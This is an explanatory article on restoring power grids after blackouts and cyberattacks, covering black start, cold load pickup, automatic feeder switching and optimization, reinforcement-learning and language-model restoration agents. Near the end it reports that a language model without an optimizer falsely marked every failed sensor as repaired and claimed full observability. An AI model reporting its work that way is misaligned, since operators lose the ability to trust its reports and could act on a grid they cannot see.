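# AI agents that restore power grids after blackouts and cyberattacks: the security risks of delegating recovery

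## How is a power grid brought back after a blackout?

After a blackout, grid operators restore power piece by piece. They start a few power plants, connect lines and substations to them, and reconnect customers in small groups, over hours or sometimes days. A restoration agent is software that chooses some of these steps, such as which switch to close, which generator to start, or which neighborhood to reconnect. An agent's authority level determines whether it only advises a human operator, acts once the operator approves, acts unless the operator vetoes the step, or acts alone. Researchers have so far tested such agents mostly in simulation.

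An attacker may have caused the blackout, and an AI agent that works from false measurements, or that an attacker has taken over, could do further harm when the grid has the least spare capacity. How much harm it could do, and how fast, depends on the physics of restoration, which is the same whether a person or a program chooses the next step.

### The parts of a grid

The transmission network carries electricity from power plants over long distances at high voltage (400 and 220 kilovolts in Spain), and the distribution network takes it from substations to customers along lower-voltage lines called feeders. Circuit breakers connect and disconnect the parts of this system. Protection relays measure current, voltage or frequency locally. If a value passes a set limit, they open a breaker without a command from the control room, often within a fraction of a second.

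Operators mainly watch two quantities, frequency and voltage. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is 50 (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Apart from brief swings, it is the same throughout a connected grid. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy in the generators' spinning rotors, so the rotors slow down and frequency falls. Voltage varies by location and can be too high in one province and normal in the next. It depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between lines and equipment without delivering any net energy. Generators can produce or absorb reactive power. Operators can also connect simpler devices such as shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage.

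Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines have no rotor that turns in step with the grid. They connect through inverters, which convert their output into alternating current. Most inverters are grid-following, which means they measure an existing voltage and feed in current to match it, so they cannot start a dead network. A grid-forming inverter can start one because it sets its own voltage and frequency.

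Control room operators see all this through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that carries measurements in from the field and commands back out. Because the measurements are incomplete and noisy, software uses them to calculate the most likely voltages and flows across the network. The result is called the state estimate.

Operators at the transmission company decide which lines to energize and in what order, and they tell power plants what to produce. Distribution companies manage the feeders from their own control rooms. Plant staff start the machines, and field crews operate the switches that can't be controlled remotely. An order from the control room can take a long time to have any effect. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, describes one such delay in its own account, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025*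 (2025). Shortly before the blackout, the control center chose a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to help hold the voltage steady, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed before it was ready.

### Black start, step by step

Operators first find out which equipment still works. They use the monitoring system where it is running and send crews and aircraft elsewhere, according to the US National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017). Restoring power is much quicker after a blackout that spread through undamaged equipment than after a hurricane that knocked down transmission towers. Operators also open breakers across the dead network so that the first power flows only where they want it.

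The next step depends on whether an adjoining grid is still running. If one is, operators can reconnect a line to it and restore power inward from the edge. Otherwise, operators need a black start, which means restarting the grid from power plants that can start without outside electricity. Most plants can't do this, because their pumps, fans and controls run on power from the grid. A hydroelectric plant often can, since a battery or a small diesel generator is enough to open the water gates and excite the generator.

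Once that first plant is running, operators energize a transmission line from it to a larger plant, which uses the power to start its own equipment. The National Academies give nuclear plants first priority because they need outside power to shut down safely. Next come other generating stations and the pumping stations that keep gas flowing to gas-fired plants.

At the same time, operators reconnect customers in small blocks, starting with hospitals and other critical loads. This also helps the grid, because large generators run poorly below a minimum output and demand on a line helps keep its voltage down. But each block must be small enough for the few running generators to handle the added load.

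Several black-start plants usually work at the same time, each in its own island. An island is an energized part of the grid that runs separately from the rest and balances its own generation and demand. To join two islands, operators bring the voltages on both sides of the open breaker close together, then adjust the generators in one island until the two frequencies nearly match. The peaks of the two voltage waves may still occur at different times. This difference in timing, called the phase angle, keeps changing as long as the frequencies differ. Operators or an automatic synchronizer close the breaker when the angle is near zero, and a relay normally blocks the command at any other time. The joined island has more spinning mass and can take larger blocks of load.

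Spain and Portugal went through most of this process after their grids collapsed at 12:33 Spanish time on April 28, 2025. According to the first chronology from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, a 400-kilovolt line from France was live again at 12:44 and the link from Morocco at 13:04. By about 13:30 several Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun black starts, and by 15:30, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, eight black-start islands were running in Spain. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describes opposite strategies: Spain began from its neighbors' grids and added black starts, while Portugal began with black starts at two plants and got help from Spain later. After failed attempts, the two Portuguese plants succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26. A line from Spain reached the Portuguese grid at 18:36, and Portugal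 finished restoring its transmission network at 00:22.

Every transmission substation in Spain was live by about 04:00, but restoring 99.95% of demand took until 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the official investigation's final report, lists black-start attempts that failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other Spanish areas. Operators had to re-energize those areas from neighboring ones. Some generating units were hard to start, and some electrical islands were hard to keep stable because they contained renewable generation that operators could not control. These problems arose even though the operators were trained and had prepared plans, and the grid was largely free of physical damage.

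One reason may be that black-start plans are, according to the National Academies, "difficult or impossible to practice", since a full test would mean shutting down the grid. Companies can still test individual plants, and the investigators want realistic black-start and island tests every three years. A plan can also assume something that the damage has made false, such as that a particular line out of the black-start plant is intact.

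### Restoring local feeders

Distribution restoration covers two different jobs. The everyday job is to deal with a fault on a feeder while the transmission grid is still live. Suppose a tree falls on the middle one of three sections. The breaker at the substation opens and all three sections lose power. The operator or a crew locates the fault from relay signals, customers' calls or smart meters, and opens the switches on either side of the damaged section. Closing the substation breaker then restores power to the first section. The third section is undamaged but cut off, so the operator checks that a neighboring feeder can carry the extra demand, then closes a normally open switch that links the two. Only customers on the middle section have to wait for the repair. Afterwards, the operator returns the switches to their normal positions, because the protection on most feeders is designed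 for power arriving from one end.

When there is no live grid to connect to, local generators and batteries have to start the feeder themselves as a microgrid, a small network that can run on its own. At least one source must be grid-forming. *Autonomous and Distributed Synchronization and Restoration of an Islanded Network of Microgrids* (2025) takes its requirements for a grid-forming inverter from an industry specification. The inverter has to build up a voltage without outside help, supply the network without exceeding its own limits (it may raise the voltage gradually), and then hold a steady reference so that others can synchronize with it. In that design, each microgrid starts separately before joining its neighbors, which assumes that each inverter can carry its own local demand.

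*Cyber Resilience of Three-phase Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates the procedure on a standard 123-node test feeder. Its planning program divides the feeder into four microgrids, starts each from one grid-forming inverter, and closes switches in stages. The smallest microgrid is complete after two stages and the two slowest after four. The program maximizes the demand restored, weighted by priority, within limits on line flows and voltage. From the second stage on, it also limits how much a grid-forming inverter's output can change in one step, to keep frequency from dropping too low.

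In the simulation, the grid-following inverters deliver a fixed output that the plan sets in advance. In one microgrid, demand rises from 371 kilowatts in the first stage to about 2,420 in the second, but the grid-forming inverter's output rises only from 371 to about 400 because the fixed sources supply nearly all of the increase. If real demand differs from the plan, the grid-forming inverter has to make up the whole difference, since it is the only one that can adjust its output.

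### How a wrong step can cause a second collapse

An energized line acts partly like a capacitor and produces reactive power whenever it is live. It also consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of the current through it. A heavily loaded line may consume more than it produces, but a line with almost no load has a surplus, which raises the voltage, especially at the far end. Early in a restoration, every line carries almost no load and few generators are running to absorb the surplus. Energizing too many long lines, or energizing one before a shunt reactor is in place at the other end, can damage insulation and transformers or make relays disconnect the generator that the island depends on.

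The Iberian blackout was a collapse of this type, although it began in an intact grid during normal operation. Half an hour before it, power flows across Europe began to oscillate. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) describes how Spanish operators switched in 11 transmission lines to calm the oscillations. This worked but made the overvoltage worse. Operators had also cut exports, which left less power on the lines and raised the voltage further. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how generators then disconnected because the voltage was too high. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again. Three groups of disconnections took out about 2,000 megawatts in about 20 seconds. Operators had connected about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity, but they switched reactors by hand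 and had no time to add the rest.

Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency falls, worked as designed but didn't stop the collapse. It compensates for too little generation, but disconnecting customers doesn't lower a voltage that is already too high. A restoration step can likewise help frequency but harm voltage, so anyone who judges steps by only one of these measures will sometimes choose badly.

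Overload is the more familiar danger. In normal operation, power has several parallel routes, and if one fails, the others share its flow. A half-rebuilt network may have only one route. If a block of customers draws more than a line or transformer on that route can carry, a relay disconnects that equipment and everything beyond it loses power. The island still connected to the generators then has more generation than demand, so its frequency jumps and the generators may trip as well.

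Closing a breaker between two islands is dangerous when their voltage waves are out of step. The voltage across the open breaker is 2V·sin(δ/2), where V is the normal voltage and δ is the phase angle between the waves. This is about 17% of V at 10 degrees, equal to V at 60 degrees, and twice V at 180 degrees. When the breaker closes, this voltage drives a sudden current through the connection, producing a torque that pulls the generators sharply toward alignment and can damage their shafts and windings. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 Hz, the angle changes by 36 degrees every second, so a command that would have been safe can be dangerous two seconds late.

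Local solar generation also complicates recovery. When operators energize a line with many solar installations, the inverters start feeding in power some minutes later, on their own timers, and the control room can't control them. Power Magazine reports that investigators warned that energizing such lines early and without coordination can cause a fragile island to collapse.

### The surge when customers return

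Reconnected customers also draw more power than they did before the outage. Normally only some of the refrigerators, water heaters and heat pumps on a feeder run at once, but after a long outage nearly all of them are off temperature and start together. Engineers call this surge cold load pickup. *Local Cold Load Pick-up Estimation Using Customer Energy Consumption Measurements* (Bajic, Bouffard and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of it to these thermostat-controlled devices. Transformers on the feeder add a brief inrush of current as they magnetize, which *Dynamic Load Behavior During Power Restoration* (Timmermann, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) models as a separate component.

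A common formula for the surge is

P(t) = P₀(1 + a·exp(−(t − t₀)/τ))

where P₀ is the normal demand, t₀ the moment of reconnection, a the size of the surge relative to normal demand, and τ the time over which the excess shrinks to about 37% of its starting value. For homes reconnected in the morning, Chao and colleagues use a = 1.33 and τ = 11.5 minutes. A feeder that normally draws 4 megawatts (MW) then draws 4 × 2.33 = 9.3 MW at reconnection, and about 6.0 MW after 11.5 minutes. Commercial customers behave differently: in the same table their morning surge is smaller (a = 0.62) but lasts far longer, with τ at 144 minutes.

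Now suppose the operator of an island expected 4 MW and scheduled the generators for that. The island is short by 5.3 MW. The missing power comes out of the rotors, whose stored energy engineers express through the inertia constant H: the number of seconds for which that energy could supply the machines' full rated output. With ratings that add up to S = 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and H = 4 seconds, the rotors hold 400 megajoules and lose 5.3 of them in the first second. Since their energy goes with the square of speed, frequency falls at first by

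f₀·ΔP/(2HS) = 50 × 5.3/(2 × 4 × 100) ≈ 0.33 Hz per second.

At that rate, the frequency would take 3 seconds to fall to 49 Hz, where European grids start to shed load, and 7.5 seconds to fall to 47.5 Hz, where generators disconnect.

The calculation assumes that the island was in balance at exactly 50 Hz, that the whole feeder came back at once, that all the generation comes from rotating machines, and that neither the generators nor the customers' equipment had yet reacted. It leaves out losses and transformer inrush. The governors, which open the fuel or water valves when frequency drops, begin to respond within seconds. With a typical setting, where a 5% fall in frequency brings a generator to full output, and enough spare capacity on every machine, the island would settle about 0.13 Hz below 50 Hz. A 100 MVA island can therefore survive this one mistake, but a smaller island, or one that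 reconnects several such feeders at once, may not.

| Case (4 MW expected) | Demand at reconnection | Initial fall in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.33, H = 4 s, 100 MVA | 9.3 MW | 0.33 Hz per second |
| a = 0.63, H = 4 s, 100 MVA | 6.5 MW | 0.16 Hz per second |
| a = 1.33, H = 2.2 s, 100 MVA | 9.3 MW | 0.60 Hz per second |
| a = 1.33, H = 4 s, 20 MVA | 9.3 MW | 1.7 Hz per second |

The lower inertia in the third row is plausible. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) puts the inertia of the whole Iberian system just before its blackout at 2.19 to 2.69 seconds.

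The surge of 1.33, however, is a high case. It goes back to measurements from German medium-voltage feeders after real outages, which Hachmann, Lammert and colleagues published in 2019. *Cold Load Pickup Model Adequacy for Power System Restoration Studies* (Hachmann, Becker and Braun, 2022) covers a larger set of 31 reconnections in Austria and Germany. The mean surge in that set is 0.63, the value in the second row, with a standard deviation of 0.39, and the median τ is just under 10 minutes. The size of the surge had almost no correlation with the length of the outage (−0.05), so it is hard to predict from the outage's length, which is the one thing an operator is sure to know.

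The same three researchers simulated a small island, with a gas turbine as its black-start plant, to test how much the surge matters. When they ignored the surge and modeled a reconnection as a step to normal demand, their estimate of the lowest frequency had a root-mean-square error of 0.30 Hz. With the decay formula the error was 0.18 Hz, and a plain step to the peak demand did just as well, so the height of the surge is what matters in the first seconds. The remaining error is about as large as the spread between the recorded events, which suggests that the formula corrects the average but is a poor guide to any single feeder. Operators therefore keep the early blocks small and let each surge die down before adding another block. In the worked example, demand takes about half an hour to come within 10% of normal.

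## What can software agents do in restoration today?

Some utilities already let software restore power without an operator's approval, but that software follows fixed rules on individual feeders. In simulation, researchers are testing more flexible agents that use optimization, reinforcement learning or language models. An agent's method doesn't determine its authority, because the same program can give an operator a plan to read or send commands directly to the switches.

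### Four levels of authority

Suppose an agent calculates that closing the switch between two feeders would restore power to 800 customers. An agent that may only advise displays the recommendation, and the operator decides whether to send the command. An agent that needs approval prepares the command and sends it once the operator confirms. An agent that acts unless vetoed announces the step, waits for a set time, and goes ahead if nobody objects. An agent that acts alone closes the switch and reports afterwards.

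The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) describes how the Boston utility NSTAR moved the same equipment from one level to another. NSTAR's operators first worked out each switching sequence themselves. Software then calculated the sequence from a simulation, but an operator had to validate it before any command went out, which is acting after approval. NSTAR tested all 166 of its automatic switching schemes this way and let them act alone in 2013. None of the systems described below uses the veto level.

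### Automatic feeder switching

Engineers call NSTAR's kind of software fault location, isolation and service restoration, or FLISR. It automates the everyday job of isolating a faulted section and supplying the customers beyond it from a neighboring feeder. It finds the fault with sensors along the feeder that detect the surge of fault current. The fault lies between the last sensor that detected the surge and the first that did not.

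The software must also estimate the demand it is about to transfer. At Pepco Holdings, a group of utilities in and around Washington, D.C., a program on a substation computer uses the demand measured just before the fault. That is reasonable when the interruption lasts less than a minute, but after hours without power, the estimate would probably be too low because of cold load pickup.

The rules are fixed, but engineers have to adapt them to each network. Southern Company, a group of utilities in the southeastern US, needed 20 feeder templates instead of the two or three its vendors first offered.

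The Department of Energy collected results from 266 FLISR operations between April 2013 and March 2014. When the software acted alone, it reduced the number of customers who lost power for five minutes or more by 55%, from an estimated 231,799 to 104,781. The reduction was 35%, from 230,388 to 148,917, when an operator had to validate the switching. Total customer-minutes without power differed much less between the two, falling 53% when the software acted alone and 47% with operator validation.

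The five-minute threshold explains most of this. An automatic sequence usually finishes within a minute and a validated one can take five minutes or more, so waiting for approval pushes many customers just past the threshold. But the comparison was not a controlled experiment. The utilities had different feeders and equipment, and the figures for what would have happened without FLISR are estimates. The report's headline savings (270,000 customers and 38 million customer-minutes) also exceed the totals in its detailed tables (about 208,000 customers and 18 million customer-minutes), perhaps because the tables cover fewer operations.

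FLISR needs a live neighboring feeder, and after a regional blackout there isn't one. It also needs working communications, and NSTAR found gaps in its radio coverage while installing the switches. The field results therefore show that software can operate switches on its own when the rest of the grid is healthy, but they are weak evidence about whether it could carry out a black start.

### Optimization

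An optimization program searches a mathematical model of the network for the plan with the highest score. In its simplest form, it maximizes

Σ wᵢ·Pᵢ·xᵢ

where Pᵢ is the demand of customer block i, wᵢ is the block's priority, and xᵢ is 1 if the plan reconnects the block and 0 if it doesn't. The plan must also satisfy constraints: generation has to match demand, no line may carry more than its rating, and voltages must stay within limits. Each switch is another yes-or-no variable, so 30 switches allow about a billion combinations. A good solver can rule out most of them without trying each one.

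Suppose an island can take on 5 MW more. One block of customers includes a hospital (2 MW, priority 10), another includes a water pumping station (3 MW, priority 4), and a third is all housing (5 MW, priority 1). The first two together score 2 × 10 + 3 × 4 = 32 and the housing scores 5, so the program reconnects the first two. But if each block at first draws 1.63 times its normal demand, the average Hachmann and colleagues measured, the first two need 8.2 MW, so the program reconnects only the hospital's block.

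The program that Chao and colleagues used to divide a test feeder into four microgrids solves a larger, multi-stage version of this problem. *Review on distribution system restoration based on multiple flexible resources* (Xing, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists three common techniques for handling uncertain demand and solar output. Stochastic programming looks for the plan that does best on average over many scenarios. Robust optimization requires the plan to work in the worst case within a stated range. Chance-constrained programming lets a plan break a limit, but only with a small, stated probability. All three depend on someone choosing realistic scenarios, ranges or probabilities beforehand.

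Engineers can read an optimizer's constraints and check its plan against them, which is a major advantage. The plan is only advice until separate software turns it into switch commands.

### Reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, most of the computation happens before the outage. A program trains on thousands of simulated faults and learns a policy, a rule that maps its observations to actions. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), a review of methods for starting local networks, describes the mathematical framework as a Markov decision process, in which the grid's next state depends only on its present state, the action taken, and chance.

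A recent example is Jun Li, in *Modeling and Optimization of Power Grid Intelligent Restoration Strategy* (2026). The test network is a simulated feeder with 33 buses, which are the points where lines and customers connect. The state includes the voltage and power at each bus, the priority of its customers, the flow on each line and the position of each switch. An action opens or closes a switch. After each action the program receives a reward:

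R = w₁·(speed of recovery) + w₂·(share of demand supplied) − w₃·(switching operations)

During training, the weights change from 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 to 0.58, 0.36 and 0.06, so by the end the penalty for extra switching is very small. The policy learns whatever behavior these weights reward, even if the designer didn't intend it. A second neural network generates new, harder faults to train the policy on.

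In the simulation, the trained policy restored 93.1% of demand with 3.9 switching operations on average, and power first returned after 8.9 seconds. Jun Li calls this result an upper limit on performance because it assumes that the policy has access to every voltage and flow. The policy can't start or adjust generators, so it does the same job as FLISR and doesn't address black start.

A trained policy can choose a step almost instantly, whereas an optimizer has to solve its problem again whenever conditions change. But the policy is a large set of numerical weights, so an operator can't tell from them why it chose a step. Small changes to its inputs can also cause it to choose a wrong step.

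### Language models that call solvers

A language model can read an outage report and answer an operator's questions, but it also produces wrong numbers that look as credible as right ones. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the model never calculate physical quantities itself. In the recommended design, the model interprets the request and chooses which software to run, a conventional solver does the calculation, and a separate check determines whether the result may reach the operator. Several earlier agents have a similar structure. GridMind connects a language model to solvers for power flow and equipment failures, and Grid-Agent tests proposed fixes in an isolated simulation.

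This arrangement keeps invented numbers from reaching the operator, but it doesn't guarantee a solution. Rojas and colleagues tested one such agent on 39 cases in which a component failure could push a simulated grid outside its limits. The agent fixed 17 of them and reduced the total violations by 52.3%. These cases involved an intact grid, which is easier to manage than one being restored.

*Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (Arka, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans the order in which crews should repair phasor measurement units, the sensors that give control rooms precisely timed voltage and current readings. The agent doesn't reconnect customers. An optimizer calculates which repairs would make the most buses observable. The language model (GPT-4o mini) requests the calculation and explains the result, and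 the operator approves or changes each step. On simulated grids of 30 and 57 buses, where a disaster had disabled between 30% and 90% of the sensors, the agent did about as well as the optimizer alone, so the language model added explanations and a way to ask questions but didn't improve the plan.

Another language model, GAIA, helps the staff who direct the power system with tasks that include black-start scenarios. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues built it by training an existing model further on power-system data (*A large language model for advanced power dispatch*, 2025).

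### A language model in the restoration loop

Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, give a language model a larger part in choosing the steps. Their framework repeats the following loop:

1. The program lists every action that the present layout of the network allows. There are four types: reconnect the customers at a bus, repair a line, close a tie switch, or start a local generator. Customers get onto the list only if an energized path reaches them.
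2. A formula ranks the actions and keeps a shortlist. The score is 0.40·O + 0.25·U + 0.35·C, where O is the priority-weighted demand that the action restores immediately, U is the demand it newly brings within reach, and C is 1 for critical customers and 0 for everyone else.
3. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, writes four to six plans of three to six actions each, using only the shortlist.
4. The program tries each plan on a copy of the simulated grid and calculates the power flow after every action. A plan fails if the calculation finds no solution, if a voltage leaves the range from 95% to 105% of normal, or if a line exceeds its rating.
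5. The language model receives these results and picks a plan.
6. The program executes the first action of that plan, updates the state of the grid and returns to step 1.

Other calls to the model set general preferences for the plans and write an explanation for the operator. If the model's output is unusable, a fixed rule takes over, although this never happened in the 118-bus tests. The model can't invent a switch or carry out a plan that fails the power-flow check.

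The formula also determines much of the result before the model receives any input. If its demand figures are in megawatts, as the size of the results suggests, then critical status counts the same as 0.875 MW of priority-weighted demand. The average bus on the standard 33-bus feeder draws about 0.12 MW.

Chowdhury and Li tested the framework on networks of 33, 69 and 118 buses. They generated 250 outages for each network and kept 25 for the final comparison. The main measure is weighted restored load, the sum of each reconnected customer's demand multiplied by its priority. Tree search, one of the methods they compared, simulates many possible sequences of steps from the current state and takes the most promising first step, without using a language model.

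| Network and step limit | Framework | Tree search | Single language-model call | Framework's runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses, 10 steps | 2.82 | 2.73 | 2.55 | 9 min |
| 33 buses, 15 steps | 4.10 | 3.97 | 3.88 | 16 min |
| 69 buses, 10 steps | 3.20 | 3.01 | 2.38 | 20 min |
| 69 buses, 15 steps | 4.28 | 4.01 | 3.51 | 37 min |
| 118 buses, 10 steps | 3.23 | 2.47 | 2.26 | 26 min |
| 118 buses, 15 steps | 4.63 | 4.47 | 3.32 | 48 min |

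The framework came first every time, but its lead over tree search is large in only one row, at 31% on 118 buses with ten steps. With fifteen steps on the same network, the lead shrinks to under 4%, and in the other four rows it is between 3% and 7%. Chowdhury and Li report no spread between scenarios, so it is hard to know whether the small leads are real. On 33 buses, the framework restored less critical demand with fifteen steps (0.51) than with ten (0.53), a 4% difference between runs that is about as large as several of the leads. None of the four actions disconnects anyone, so the five extra steps can't lower that number unless the framework had chosen differently earlier on.

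The framework's advantage over reinforcement learning looks much bigger, but the Q-network it was compared with seems to have been poorly trained. The network, which estimates the long-term reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, scored 1.98 on 118 buses with ten steps and 3.21 with fifteen. It had only 200 outages to learn from, and on 69 buses its score fell from 2.24 to 2.07 when it was allowed more steps. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what reinforcement learning could do with more training.

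A single call to the same language model, given the same shortlist, did worse than tree search in every row. Chowdhury and Li credit the framework's average gain of 25.8% over the single call to dividing the work among specialized calls. The gain could also come from the power-flow results, which the framework has when it chooses a plan. The single call has to write its plans and choose between them in one answer, apparently before those results exist. The framework also processes nearly four times as much text, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

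On the 118-bus network, the framework takes fifteen steps of about three minutes each. That would be acceptable during a restoration that lasts hours, but it's far too slow to stop a collapse like Spain's, where the main generator losses took about 20 seconds. A faster language model might not help much, because most of the time probably goes into the simulations. The single call handled about a quarter as much text on that network and still took 41 minutes. The framework costs roughly $0.42 per outage, so cost is not an obstacle.

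Chowdhury and Li present the framework as decision support, but in the experiment the program acted alone on a simulated grid, with no operator approving its steps. They didn't test whether operators find the explanations useful or would catch a bad step by reading them. The simulation is also easier than a real grid. Repairing a line counts as one step, just like closing a switch, and if an action breaks a limit, the program resets the grid to its earlier state, which a real operator can't do once a step has tripped a generator.

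The design also assumes that the observed state of the grid is correct. The list of actions, the shortlist and the copy used for testing are all based on that state, so if a breaker were wrongly recorded as closed, all three would contain the error.

### What is in service in late 2026

Fixed-logic feeder switching is established technology. Georgia Power alone had 100 such schemes covering more than 360,000 customers by 2014. POWER Magazine's *Advanced Power Grid Sensors and Switches Reduce Downtime and Improve System Reliability* describes a newer one at PPL Electric Utilities in Pennsylvania, which won the magazine's smart grid award in 2022.

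In the United States, AI that could help with restoration is still being tested. The science news site AZoM reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are evaluating tools to help operators during storms, wildfires and attacks. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of grid physics and are being tested in the laboratory's own operating center. One of the laboratory's researchers describes the output as information that "the human can then use to make an informed decision", which puts the tools at the advise level. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the work supports the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which also funds other AI tools for grid operators. In demonstration projects, a model from Argonne National Laboratory and its partners analyzed possible grid configurations 4,000 times faster than most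 utilities can (MeriTalk, 2026).

Chinese companies have gone further in putting AI into daily operation. After a typhoon in July 2025, a dispatcher in Jiaxing handled a tripped line with help from Qihang, a system developed by the local branch of State Grid. The developer calls Qihang a virtual chief dispatcher, but China Daily (2025) describes it as an auxiliary decision-making system. China Southern Power Grid (2026) has demonstrated an agent that writes a network planning report in ten minutes, but such planning is done long before any outage.

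Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) describes AI that forecasts river flow and helps schedule a 10-gigawatt complex of hydroelectric, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. It also describes software that sets when electric cars charge and when they feed power back, within limits their owners choose. The charging software probably comes closest to a learning system that controls equipment without approval for each step, but it adjusts car batteries on a working grid and doesn't operate breakers or reconnect customers.

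None of these accounts describes a utility or grid operator that lets a learning system switch grid equipment without human approval. That doesn't rule out the practice, because most of the accounts are announcements from the United States and China, and companies rarely publish exactly what their software may do on its own.

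## What changes when the grid is dark, damaged or still under attack?

Most of the agents described so far start with a complete and correct picture of the grid. In a real restoration, measurements may be missing, the damaged network may differ from the one on record, and the few running generators leave little room for error. The agent may also face conditions its training never covered. After a cyberattack, an intruder may still have access, so the readings that do arrive could be false.

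### Losing measurements and communications

After a cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015, the US federal energy regulator, FERC (2017), studied whether utilities could restore power without SCADA. Its staff and NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, examined the plans of eight volunteer utilities. All eight expected to be able to restore power without SCADA, but more slowly. Their black-start plants can start without it, and crews can operate switches and synchronize islands on site. Crews would read voltages from substation meters and report them by phone or radio, while plant staff controlled the frequency. In the control room, some utilities would track energized lines with colored pins on a paper diagram.

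The utilities had plans, but most had never practiced a restoration without SCADA. The study team also favored companies with experience of major outages, so the average utility may be less prepared. The regulators' next joint study, in May 2018, covered black-start plants, according to Mondaq's *FERC, NERC and Regional Entity Staff Issue Joint Report*, so it didn't test these plans further.

Losing SCADA hampers an agent more than an operator, who can phone a substation for a meter reading. An agent connected only to SCADA gets no readings unless someone types them in. Some of the utilities were considering manual entry to keep their normal displays working. It could also supply an agent, but slowly and with mistakes. Substation meters generally show amperes, while control rooms work in megawatts. A reading of 200 amperes on a 138-kilovolt line means at most √3 × 138 × 0.2 ≈ 48 megawatts.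 If someone enters it as 200 megawatts, the agent will treat the line as carrying more than four times its real load.

The problem gets worse as substation batteries run down. FERC found that these batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight utilities thought that recovery from a widespread blackout could take more than a day. An agent might receive good data from a substation in the second hour and none in the tenth, even if no more equipment has broken. Re-energizing the substation before its battery runs out would keep its measurements available, but an agent that ranks steps only by the demand they restore would ignore this benefit.

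The Iberian blackout shows how long batteries may have to last. The Spanish government dates the restoration in Spain from 12:33 on April 28, when the grid collapsed, to 14:36 the next day. Modern Power Systems reports that almost half of the country had power again by 22:00, and the last Spanish transmission substations came back at about 04:00. A substation with an eight-hour battery and no backup generator could have run out at 20:33 and spent more than seven hours without power for its own equipment. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the European investigation, recommends guaranteeing telecommunications for at least 24 hours, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. That would have covered nearly all of the Spanish restoration.

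Backup power can also fail immediately. Chile's national grid collapsed at 15:16 on February 25, 2025, and the transmission company Transelec lost its SCADA system at the same moment (Transelec, 2025). The batteries in its control building couldn't keep the system running, and the backup generator didn't start automatically. Staff began starting it by hand four minutes later. They also tried to switch to a backup control center, but the SCADA software there wouldn't start properly. Crews operated equipment inside the substations and connected several power plants before SCADA came back at 17:39, almost two and a half hours after the collapse.

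Losing SCADA may have slowed the first two hours of the recovery, although Transelec denies that it caused any delay. In a letter defending itself to the national grid coordinator, the company points out that full supply returned several hours after SCADA did, but this shows only that other problems lasted longer. The crews' work shows that people on site can continue when operators in the control room can't see the grid. An agent running in the same building could have lost its data, its connection to the switches and its own power all at once.

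One utility in the FERC study has a rule for lost contact. If the order to start is delayed, staff at its black-start plants start the generators on their own, but they don't connect them to the grid until the control room tells them to. An agent could follow a similar rule by preparing equipment while it is cut off and leaving a person to operate every switch that would energize a line.

Early in a restoration, state-estimation software can't analyze the blacked-out area, even with SCADA working, because it is designed for energized networks. Utilities instead use power-flow studies prepared in advance, which some engineers update with readings from the field. The software becomes more important as islands grow and join. One utility planned to replace it, if necessary, with a model that staff would update every several hours. If an agent used that model to test a switching step, the grid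 might have changed since the last update.

### Repairing the sensors first

Arka and colleagues' framework addresses missing measurements by ordering sensor repairs. It counts a bus as observable if that bus or a neighboring one has a working phasor measurement unit. Suppose five buses, A to E, lie in a row and all their sensors have failed. Repairing the sensor at B makes A, B and C observable, and repairing the one at D adds D and E. Repairing the sensors at A and B instead would leave D and E unobservable.

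The framework divides the grid into zones and scores each one:

I = αW + β(1 − O)

where W is the zone's importance, O is the share of its buses that are observable, and the weights α and β add up to 1. A zone with a hospital and few working sensors therefore gets more of the available repairs, and a fully observable zone gets none. The optimizer plans three rounds of repairs ahead but proposes only the first, then plans again once the operator has approved or changed it. Separate software checks each of the language model's requests before running it.

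On the 57-bus grid, the framework was least reliable when an operator would need it most, with heavy damage and few repair crews. When 70% of the sensors had failed, it finished every run in as many steps as the optimizer alone. At 90%, it left about 22% of the runs unfinished and needed 7.8% more steps on average. Most of the unfinished runs had three or four zones but only one or two repairs per round. Some had too few repairs to divide among the zones. In others, the language model stopped early when observability was no longer improving, or reached its output limit.

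Arka and colleagues also tested a language model without the optimizer. When asked for the whole plan at once, it marked every failed sensor as repaired and reported full observability, although most of the grid still wasn't visible to operators.

The full framework's explanations were better. In eight repair rounds, all of its explanations agreed with ones written by a person. But that person worked from the same program outputs as the model, so the agreement shows that the model reported the outputs faithfully, not that operators would notice a bad plan.

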